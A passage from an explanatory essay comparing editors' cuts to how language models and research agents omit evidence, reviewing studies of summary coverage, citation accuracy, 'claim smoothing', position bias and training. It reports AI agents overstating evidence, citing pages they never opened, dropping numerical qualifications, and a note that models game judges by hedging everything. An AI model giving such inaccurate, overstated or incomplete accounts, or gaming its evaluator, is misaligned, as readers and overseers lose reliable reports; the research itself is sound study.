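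Training made a larger difference than moving to GPT-5-mini. Elaraby and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 models on summaries written by a larger model, and most of the improvement came from the first ten examples. This suggests that the models could already find much of the missing material but hadn't learned to include it in a summary. The best version of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.79. In a typical version, missing facts fell from 30% to 17% and wrong facts from 12% to 9%. Omissions were still about twice as common as errors, but the gap was much smaller than in the original study.

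Training on summaries by human experts worked less well. It helped the smallest models but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage from 0.66 to 0.53. Some of the resulting summaries described the procedure or one side's allegations and left out the court's decision, the opposite of what the editors did. The researchers suspect that 1,000 examples were too few for the models to learn the experts' style.

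Other studies of larger models also found that omission is common, but they don't separate claims from evidence. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on long American court cases. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured only 55% of the checklist information in expert summaries, although 67% of what it reported was right. Lyu and Ke did look at the parts of a paper, and found that very short summaries by both models and researchers move from background to conclusions, much as abstracts do. That finding covers the order of the material but not how much of each part survived.

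In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' summaries cover at different levels of detail. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the full text of 16 recent novels and asked for summaries that answered particular questions. They had already sorted the relevant content of each passage into a central theme, supporting ideas, and the specific facts or evidence behind those ideas. On questions about meaning rather than plot, the models covered 76% to 90% of the themes, 43% to 54% of the supporting ideas and 11% to 27% of the specific facts.

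Some of the drop is unavoidable, so this may be weaker support for the data prediction than it looks. A passage has many more details than themes, so any short answer will lose a larger share of the details. The questions may also have revealed some of the themes. But lack of space doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, because longer answers covered no more of the details than shorter ones. The details in a novel also don't have to prove its theme, and Deng and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on scientific papers, where the details are often the evidence.

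## Research agents that keep citations but overstate the evidence

In most of the studies so far, a person chose the text and gave it to the model. A research agent is a language model that searches for documents itself, reads some of them and writes a report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one called Deep Research.

These reports are full of references, the first thing Darwin and Frazer cut. This is only weak evidence against the reference prediction, because developers build the agents to cite sources and researchers usually tell them to. The reports are more useful for testing whether a summary that keeps its references also keeps the data behind its claims and the limits on them.

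### What a working link guarantees

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in reports by 14 models. They tested whether each link opened, then used an LLM to judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence that cited it.

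For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of pages that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The method may understate the agents' accuracy, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the citation was not meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also cites an earlier check, FACT, which found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

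Agents cited evidence less accurately when they were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (such as searches) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claims they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers blame information overload, although agents that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

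Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine search and research tools as they stood in August 2025. For each answer they made two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources supported it. Comparing the grids gives

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79%. Gemini's score is 50% in the paper's table but 40% in its text. An LLM judge filled in the support grid, and its decisions correlated only moderately (0.62) with people's.

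The audit also included 168 questions on debated topics. GPT-5's deep research mode presented only one side in 55% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 95%. Many questions invited one-sided answers, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. A citation check can't detect this problem, since every statement in a one-sided answer may have a source that supports it.

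### How a claim loses its conditions but keeps its source

Suppose an agent writes "A short nap improves older adults' memory" and cites the invented nap trial. The citation would probably pass a citation check, just as the trial's opening sentence would pass most faithfulness checks, even though the claim leaves out the limits on the finding.

Citing several papers makes the problem harder to catch. If a second paper found no benefit in people with insomnia, the agent might cite it only for its definition of a nap. Each citation would be correct, but the claim would be broader than the two papers together support. A normal citation check tests whether some cited document supports the claim, but finding the missing condition requires comparing the claim with everything the report cites.

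Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this problem smoothing. By their definition, a claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from combined evidence, some of the evidence supports at least part of it, and the whole conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. They measure it with a method called SmoothScore, which has five steps:

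1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any caveats in the same or neighbouring sentences.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches every cited document for supporting evidence, and another searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model lists the topics that bear on the conclusion, called aspects, and merges duplicates.
4. A model files each piece of evidence under its aspect, whichever side it supports.
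5. A judge compares the conclusion with the sorted evidence and decides the smallest change that would make it faithful.

The size of that change sets the score.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Revise the scope, comparison or certainty, but keep the main point |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or call the evidence mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

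Singha Roy and colleagues call claims that score 3 or more materially smoothed, and those that score 4 or 5 severely smoothed.

### One claim against its evidence

One question was which of two approaches to building models that handle both images and text looks more promising. The first splits an image into tokens and predicts them in sequence, as a language model does with words. The second, diffusion, starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a picture. GPT Luna 5.6, an OpenAI model with web search, answered that for a single general-purpose model the token approach "appears more promising than a Stable-Diffusion-centered architecture". It listed Emu3, a token-based model, among the strongest evidence.

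The Emu3 paper does support this, since Emu3 beat the diffusion model SDXL when people rated their pictures. But a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test of how well pictures match their prompts. SmoothScore put both results under the same aspect, performance and efficiency. Other evidence suggested that diffusion or hybrid models sometimes improve faster with size and need less computing power.

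The judge gave the claim a 4. The evidence showed that the token approach works and is improving quickly, but not that it is better overall. Luna cited a real source and hedged with "appears", but left out results that would have changed the comparison.

The score doesn't depend on which side has more evidence. Another report predicted that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training a model on problems whose answers can be checked automatically) would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The search found 61 items for this claim and 77 against it, but the judge gave it only a 2. Most of the objections were about where the method works or what it costs, and the report had not claimed that the method would work everywhere or replace every alternative.

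### Seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four collections: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. The table gives the range of each system's mean scores across the four collections. The other columns are for ResearcherBench, the largest collection, with 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Mean score, four collections | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Documents per report |
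|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.66–1.95 | 29% | 3% | 9 |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.82–1.93 | 27% | 2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 52% | 4% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 60% | 6% | 22 |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 61% | 7% | 17 |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55% | 12% | 10 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 93% | 35% | 39 |

The GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search, while DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. Every system materially smoothed more than a fifth of its claims in every collection, though the rate varied widely between systems. Gemini scored badly. It also wrote the longest reports and used the most documents, but that may not be the reason, because within each system, reports that used more documents were hardly more smoothed than those that used fewer.

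Some smoothed claims combined findings that nobody had tested together. In one report, the agent claimed that three efficiency methods would together keep a huge model fast, although the evidence covered each method only separately. Other smoothed claims extended a result beyond its original setting or used language that was too conclusive. A claim that one technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data scored 5 because the evidence showed only that the technique reduces the problem. Smoothed claims seemed especially likely when a question required the agent to choose between two approaches.

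### Why smoothing is not the same as omission

A report can omit evidence without smoothing its claims, and vice versa. "Studies of napping and memory have had mixed results" gives no figures, sample sizes or names, but could be a fair conclusion and score 1. Another report might describe every trial accurately, including the failures, and still conclude that napping "definitively" improves memory. Combining separate findings into an untested conclusion adds a claim that none of the sources contains.

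The two overlap when the missing material is a condition on the claim, as in the nap example. Even then, SmoothScore checks for caveats only in or near the sentence that makes the claim, so a report that puts its limitations in a separate section could score poorly even though a careful reader would find them.

SmoothScore is therefore evidence about the strength prediction, and it extends the findings on overgeneralization from summaries of single papers to reports that combine many. It can't show that agents lose data at a higher rate than they lose claims, because the judge's instructions don't require a claim to mention every finding. Singha Roy and colleagues didn't score any reports written by people, so their results don't show whether human reviewers smooth less.

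Another of their experiments gives some indirect evidence about missing data. They asked Luna and Sonnet 5 to revise their ResearcherBench reports using the evidence SmoothScore had collected. Scores on expert-written rubrics rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points respectively, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without new material. The originals had apparently left out things experts wanted. But the revised reports were two to three times as long, so a fair test would need to hold length constant.

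### How far to trust the scores

Two of the authors independently scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5, the judge, gave exactly the same score as the first author for 56% of the claims and came within one point for 93%. The two authors agreed with each other about as often, at 58% and 96%. (The paper gives slightly different values for another agreement statistic in its text and its table.)

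The first author agreed with GPT-5 less often on the claims that matter most, confirming only 62% of those it rated as materially smoothed. GPT-5's ratings may therefore overstate how common smoothing is, though the first author presumably flagged some claims that GPT-5 passed. Independent experts might have disagreed with GPT-5 more, since the authors knew what they were looking for.

All 73 claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini. The first author gave Luna an average score of 1.96 and Gemini 2.71, while GPT-5 gave them 1.71 and 3.04. The ranking is the same, but the gap is almost twice as large with GPT-5 as the judge. Favouritism towards another OpenAI model probably doesn't explain the ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also put the three systems in that order as judges. No person checked the scores given to either Claude system, so Claude's place in the table depends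 entirely on GPT-5.

### Citing pages without opening them

Agents often cite pages they haven't opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and 45 of its 65 reports cited only pages it had not opened. It worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, roughly one short paragraph. An excerpt that short can easily contain a finding but not its limits. If it comes from an abstract, the abstract may already overstate the finding.

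Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 34 of its 1,458 cited pages (2%), and Opus 5.5 opened about 1%. These figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form. The researchers could see when a Claude model fetched a whole page but not how much it had already read in the search results. Gemini Deep Research doesn't show any of its browsing, so nobody outside Google can calculate its rate.

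Opening cited pages isn't enough to prevent smoothing. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench but still materially smoothed 55% of its claims. A separate model read each page and gave QUEST only the passages relevant to QUEST's stated goal, which could easily have filtered out evidence outside that goal.

### Giving agents the documents and telling them to be careful

Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether it would help to turn off web search and give Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents cited in their original reports. They also tested instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into stronger conclusions and use conclusive language only with clear support. The table shows the percentage of claims that were materially smoothed on 61 ResearcherBench questions.

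| What the agent was given | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped a little by itself, but the two worked much better together. For Luna, the instructions alone cut smoothing by about 4 percentage points and the documents alone by 6, while the combination cut it by 17. This is probably because an agent can't report a condition it hasn't read and may not think to include one it has.

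In one example, Luna compared LIMO and s1, two papers on training reasoning models with very little data. After a web search, it wrote that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", which scored 4. With the full papers, it wrote that LIMO reports higher scores on three named tests, but differences in evaluation prevent a controlled comparison. This claim scored 1 and restored some of the evidence as well as the limit. With both the full papers and instructions, the matching claim scored 3, so the combination didn't improve every claim.

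The instructions closely resemble the judge's criteria, so the agents may have improved partly because they were told how they would be judged. ChatGPT's prompt for the Cochrane summaries also included much of the marking scheme. Still, these instructions reduced smoothing, unlike the general request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so specific instructions again seem to work better.

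### Quotes that prove only part of a claim

A report is also easier to check if it quotes the exact words that support each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether models can do this. They wrote 222 medical questions with the help of a language model and gave 14 models the relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to add a short, word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. A program checked the wording, and an LLM judge decided whether the quotes supported the whole claim.

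| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | After searching the same sections for missing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but the quotes often supported only part of the claim. For example, it wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote supported the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start.

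The last column shows that when Opus 5 didn't fully support a claim, it had usually read the missing evidence but hadn't shown it to the reader. An LLM judge searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read and found enough support to raise the share of fully supported claims from 37% to 85%. This supports the data prediction fairly directly, since Opus 5 kept the claim and a valid reference but dropped some of the supporting material.

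The prompt may have contributed by asking for short quotes. Telling the models that the quotes must support every point improved most models' results, but a gap remained. Longer claims were also harder to support, but both Claude models that Zhang and colleagues examined for length did worse than GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length. The judge seems reliable here because it agreed closely with two of the authors on a sample of 70 cases.

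A report can contain many claims that its quotes don't fully support, even if few of them are exaggerated. Of the 401 such claims by Opus 5, 347 only added a detail. The other 54 overstated the strength of a recommendation, the range of people it applied to or the evidence for a cause.

### Which documents the agent finds

SmoothScore accepts whatever documents the agent cites. If an agent finds only favourable studies, a one-sided conclusion can match all of them and score 1. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) examines this problem by fixing a pool of documents in advance and checking whether the ones an agent opens are representative of the pool. Each document gets an evidence score Y between −1 and 1, depending on which side it supports and how strongly. For a pool of N documents, the overall balance of evidence is

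θ* = (1 / N) × Σ Yᵢ, summed over every document i in the pool

Suppose six documents score 0.5 and four score −0.5. The balance is 0.1, so the evidence is close to evenly split. An agent that opens only three of the favourable documents will see an average of 0.5. It could describe and cite all three accurately and still give a misleading picture of the ten. In the paper's model of the search process, early documents can also influence later queries and the decision to stop, so a lopsided start could affect the rest of the search.

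### Agents compared with Cochrane reviews

Comparing an agent's conclusions with an expert review of the whole literature is a stricter test than comparing them with the agent's own sources. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026) built such a test, SciConBench, from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. They turn each review's objectives into a question and treat its authors' conclusions as the answer. An agent has to find the evidence and write a one-paragraph conclusion.

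A model then splits both conclusions into atomic facts, and an LLM judge compares them. The two main measures are

precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the authors' conclusions that the agent's conclusion supports

If an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers 4 of the authors' 10 facts, its recall is 0.4. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.42 here.

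Agents could do well by simply finding the Cochrane review online. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues created a "clean room" that blocked Cochrane pages and search results published after the review. They used 268 reviews that were too recent to have been in the main models' training data, and tested eight systems:

- GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro
- OpenAI's o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research
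- Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro and sonar-deep-research
- the open agent DR Tulu

o3-deep-research had the best clean-room F1, 0.337, compared with 0.508 without the restrictions. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and both OpenAI agents. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a newer set of 185 reviews. The six other models tested then, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312, scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

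These scores don't mean that agents are only a third as good as experts. The authors' conclusions scored 0.95 when compared with themselves, and no second team of experts answered the same questions. The agents also wrote more. In the clean room, o3-deep-research stated about 30 facts per conclusion, while the authors stated about 10. Any fact that wasn't in the review lowered the agent's precision, even if it was true.

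The errors are more useful for testing the prediction about strength. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, a diet designed to lower blood pressure, helps to prevent cardiovascular disease. In the Cochrane review, the diet's effect on major cardiovascular outcomes was inconclusive, and the certainty of the evidence was rated low to very low. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs, and in 18 of them they found problems with how the agent had combined the evidence. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even when they had found the Cochrane review. Others invented precise effect sizes, which is arguably worse than leaving the figures out.

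But some errors understated the evidence. In one, o3-deep-research reported that early surgery for a type of brain bleed brought no significant improvement, while the Cochrane review concluded that surgery may improve recovery and reduce deaths. In others, agents described fairly certain evidence as weak. The researchers did not count how often agents overstated and understated findings, so SciConBench can't show which was more common.

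They also tested three tools that the public or doctors already use, this time without blocking the Cochrane reviews.

| Tool | F1 | Share of the authors' facts covered | Conclusions with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 52% | 51% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 34% | 56% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 35% | 59% |

OpenEvidence, which is designed for clinicians, did best but still left out almost half of the authors' facts. The contradiction rates look high because one mistake is enough for a conclusion containing dozens of facts to count. Only 3% to 6% of the tools' individual facts contradicted the reviews. As with the small models that ARC tested, omissions were much more common than outright errors.

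## Whether editors and models leave evidence out for the same reasons

Models often leave out evidence, as editors do, but editors' omissions help predict a model's only if the causes are similar. A model that drops figures to fit a 100-word limit is much like an editor with a page limit, and should keep more of them if the limit is raised. A model that never received the figures, because software lost the tables while converting a PDF to text, would leave them out at any length. Researchers have tested several possible causes, mostly one at a time and seldom on whole research papers.

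### Too little room

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. One collection was 200 abstracts of randomised trials. GPT-4o generated questions that such summaries typically answer, and the researchers grouped similar questions, leaving 21. They split each abstract's answers to these questions into atomic claims and measured the share of those claims that each summary supported.

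Even 10-word summaries included the study's topic and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The models therefore include some evidence when they have room, but they put the topic first, much as an editor would. But the abstracts averaged only 290 words, and at 200 words GPT-4o still left out about a fifth of the answers and Llama 3.1 almost a third. The two models wrote summaries of similar length, so the word limit can't explain the difference.

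Longer summaries don't always include more evidence. In Deng and colleagues' study, longer answers about novels covered no more of the details than shorter ones. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), 150-token summaries scored slightly higher than 50-token ones for overall quality (4.51 against 4.28) but lower for factual consistency (0.281 against 0.486). Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were more informative than the models' despite being shorter, and that neither more specific prompts nor asking the models to correct their own drafts removed that advantage.

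How a model writes a summary also affects what it leaves out. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had people rate summaries on five-point scales. GPT-5 scored 4.48 for completeness but only 3.17 for conciseness. When GPT-4.1 first picked out important sentences and then used them to write a summary, it scored 2.77 for completeness and 4.42 for conciseness. This method resembles abridgement, and it can lose essential material. Its summary of a guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks left out the step of cutting the slices into sticks.

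### Evidence stored somewhere else

Frazer felt able to cut his references because readers could find them in the full edition. In *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing*, Kim (2026) tested a similar situation with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The models received the results of 12 computer simulations of how a material takes up water. All 12 used reasonable settings, but the highest result was about 80 times the lowest. The draft paper reported only one result, and the models had to add a sentence of at most 25 words about it.

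Kim counted how often the sentence included a numerical qualification, meaning a figure showing how far the reported result was from the experimental one or how much the 12 results varied. The models also wrote a separate note each time. The table shows what happened when the instructions provided a place outside the paper for the detailed comparison.

| Where the detailed comparison should go | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
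|---|---|---|
| No place specified | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The research group's repository | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| The paper's Supporting Information | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| The model's own working notes | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The repository, plus "Be accurate and complete" | 0 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| The repository, plus a rule to keep any qualification that affects the result beside it | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

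In almost every attempt, Sonnet moved the qualification to the repository along with the detail, though nobody had told the models to leave the qualification out of the paper.

Sonnet's omission resembles Frazer's cut but seems to have a different reason. Frazer cared whether readers could consult the fuller version. Sonnet left out the qualification every time, both when the repository was public and when Kim told it that readers could not see the repository. It kept the qualification most often when the comparison went into notes that readers would never see. Kim could not identify what about the repository caused the omission.

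When the models wrote paragraphs of up to 120 words, every paragraph included some numerical qualification. All 30 of Sonnet's paragraphs summarised how much the 12 results varied, but when the instructions gave the comparison a place in the repository, 6 of 30 left this out. Kim points out that the sentence and paragraph tasks differed in more than length, so comparing them doesn't prove that lack of room caused the omissions. The scoring was also automatic. The draft's table still showed the reported and experimental values side by side, so readers could have seen the gap between them, but not the eightyfold spread.

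### What the model treats as important

Strauss wanted to cut Beauvoir's quotations because he thought they obscured her conclusions, while Parshley thought readers needed them. To compare the priorities implied by models' summaries with experts' views, Trienes and colleagues asked three physicians to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a summary of a trial to answer each of a set of questions. They also asked models for the same ratings, and converted the summaries' actual coverage of each question to the same scale.

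| Information about the trial | Coverage in models' summaries | Models' rating when asked | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Main treatment | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Results compared between groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| How researchers selected and divided participants | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

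The models and physicians agreed about the main outcome, but the models' summaries gave much more space to recommendations than to the statistics behind them. The physicians wanted the statistics to get more space than the recommendations, and one said that drawing out the implications was "a job for the reader". On this point, the models were closer to Strauss and the physicians to Parshley.

When asked, the models rated statistical results as fairly important, so the omissions weren't caused by a failure to identify them as important. This may be why itemised prompts help, since a model that can list what a summary should contain won't necessarily include it when simply asked to summarise.

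The comparison has weaknesses. A trial usually reports several statistics, so a summary that gave only the most important one would get partial credit, while a recommendation may need only a sentence. The physicians also rated questions instead of writing summaries, and people don't always include what they say matters. The models covered the selection of participants better than the physicians thought necessary, so they don't simply share the editors' priorities.

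Across all 21 questions, the correlation between GPT-4o's coverage and the physicians' ratings was only 0.24. A baseline that chose text at random did about as well, at 0.31. The physicians agreed with one another more, at 0.46, but were still far from sharing a common standard.

*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) found a better match with ordinary readers, comparing a model's choices with passages they had highlighted on pages they chose to read. An old method based on word frequency did half as well as the model. Models may therefore be able to pick out some of what catches a general reader's attention, which isn't the same as what a doctor needs to judge a trial.

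### Where the evidence appears

Language models sometimes use information less well because of where it appears in their input. An editor can turn back to any page, and Parshley's letters contain no sign that he cut a passage because it came in the middle of a chapter.

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, traced pairs of neighbouring words in summaries back to the source. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on ten collections of documents. Human summaries usually drew more on the beginning of a document than on the rest, but the models' summaries did so much more strongly, especially with research papers. The models' summaries drew most on the first and last tenths of the text that fitted into the model's input.

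A model that neglects the middle of a paper could accidentally reproduce the editors' pattern of keeping claims and dropping evidence, because many papers state their claims in the introduction and conclusion and put the methods and results in between. But Ravaut and colleagues did not sort the neglected material into claims and evidence. A paper's opening also often repeats its findings, so a summary phrase that matches the opening doesn't prove that the model ignored the results section.

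Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether the source supported what models wrote about each part of it. Support was usually weakest for sentences about the middle of the source. But when the researchers moved the most important sections of scientific papers to the middle, GPT-4o's average faithfulness hardly changed, going from 91.3% to 92.2% in one collection.

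Position mattered far more with very long inputs. For sets of 100 documents, faithfulness was 62.7% when the most important documents came first and 84.6% when they came last. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle helped there in only some of the collections, and summarising the documents separately before merging the summaries reduced faithfulness.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces models' tendency to favour beginnings and endings to training that rewards recalling both early and recent information. It also notes a similar pattern in human memory. An editor working from memory might therefore do the same, but editors abridge a book with the text in front of them.

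The problem has shrunk in newer models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, whereas earlier research had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. DeepSeek models' accuracy varied even less when they reasoned at length before answering. However, each question specified what information to find, which a request for a summary doesn't do.

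Position can still have a small effect on summaries. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash sets of three news articles about abortion in every possible order. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but two other automatic measures showed no significant difference. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), changing the order of news articles usually changed the scores by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Elaraby and Litman's position results for graphics papers were mostly too weak to distinguish from zero. When a recent model summarizes a single paper, position is probably a minor cause of missing evidence.

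### What training rewards

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one raters would choose. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters preferred short, confident answers, this training could teach a model to cut evidence, much as Strauss asked for cuts because he pictured an impatient American reader.

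Raters seem to prefer longer answers, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects research showing that raters choose longer answers disproportionately often, and that training can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between length and one reward model's scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that raters typically favour thorough explanations with supporting evidence over brief, vague answers, including in summaries.

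It is hard to tell whether raters prefer longer outputs for their length or their content. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Either way, preference training is an unlikely cause of missing data, and the raters seem not to be much like the reader Strauss had in mind.

Training could more plausibly remove qualifiers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, but it reports no experiment of its own. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI system's statements. When only wrong statements were hedged, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. When the system chose which statements to hedge, it also hedged some correct ones, and acceptance of these fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences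 in that second test were not statistically significant. People may also prefer a hedged statement to a falsely confident one, even if they hesitate to act on it.

At least one training method penalises hedging directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions and reduces the reward when a caption contains too many expressions such as "possibly" or "may be". If R is the original reward, n the number of such expressions and n₀ the number allowed for a caption of that length, the new reward is

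R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − n₀))

One method for training models to write captions cuts the reward by about 10% for one excess hedge and about 39% for five, to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything. If applied to research summaries, the same penalty could lead a model to drop a "may" that the evidence requires. But this is only one method, and it is for captions, so it can't explain the overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee found.

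### Learning from human summaries

Models could also learn the editors' habit by imitation. Ravaut and colleagues note that popular training collections include human-written summaries of news and conversations. For research, a widely used collection pairs scientific papers with their abstracts, which serve as the correct summaries. Medical abstracts often omit details of the study's design or the harms it found, so a model that learned to reproduce such abstracts would learn to omit those details too.

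*Abstracts or full text?* (2026) offers some indirect support. In its comparison, models given only abstracts did better at writing summaries for the public than models given full papers. Both collections it used contain human-written summaries, and in one of them these are short summaries by the papers' own authors. If the human summaries contain little that isn't in the abstract, a model would gain nothing by adding evidence from the full paper. Or the full papers may have contained too much distracting material. Counting the figures, sample sizes and design details in the human summaries would help show which explanation is right.

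Models can also fail to imitate human summaries. When Elaraby and colleagues trained models on legal experts' summaries, some of the models' summaries left out the court's decision, which the experts would have been unlikely to do. But if a model does learn successfully from human summaries, it should tend to leave out the same kinds of things they do.

### Evidence that never reaches the model

Older models often received only part of a paper. *Less is More* (2026) explains that limits on input length forced researchers to cut papers short, split them or select passages before a model could summarise them. The smallest limit in Ravaut's study was about 2,000 tokens, less than a third of the average length of the scientific papers in Yuan and Zhang's collection (about 6,500 tokens). GPT-5 can take in 400,000 tokens, so this is no longer a problem for a single article.

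Cutting off the end of a paper removes whatever is there, including conclusions and limitations. Darwin, by contrast, chose what to keep, and he still stated the main limit on natural selection when he cut his references. Both kinds of cut could leave summaries that look equally short of evidence.

File conversion can cause a similar loss. If software extracts the words from a PDF but skips the charts, the model can't report anything shown only in a chart. If the software drops the footnotes, the model also loses any references in them. Researchers sometimes make such cuts on purpose. Thelwall, for example, removed the reference lists from articles before giving them to a model. A summary of one of those articles could not have reproduced the list, so its absence would not be evidence of the model's priorities.

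Models seem to handle tables well if the tables arrive intact. When Yuan and Zhang supplied scientific tables as structured text, the models' descriptions scored 98% to 100% on an automatic measure of agreement with the tables, whichever method the models used. The descriptions were therefore accurate, but they may still have omitted important figures. The models also had little need to leave anything out, because the inputs averaged only 217 tokens and the human descriptions were more than half that length. The result doesn't show how often tables are damaged before they reach a model. Measuring that would require comparing the original PDF with the converted text.

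Research agents can also miss evidence on pages that they cite without opening. Missing input is only part of the cause, since the full documents helped Singha Roy and colleagues' agents much more when they came with careful instructions. Editors usually have the whole book, so we can learn little from their habits about what an agent will miss when it has read only an excerpt.

### When editors are a useful guide

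Editors' cuts should best predict a model's omissions when the summary is very short, or when the model has learned from human summaries. A 50-word summary of a trial will probably give the topic and main outcome and omit much of the design and statistics. A popular summary of the same trial written by a person might well do the same.

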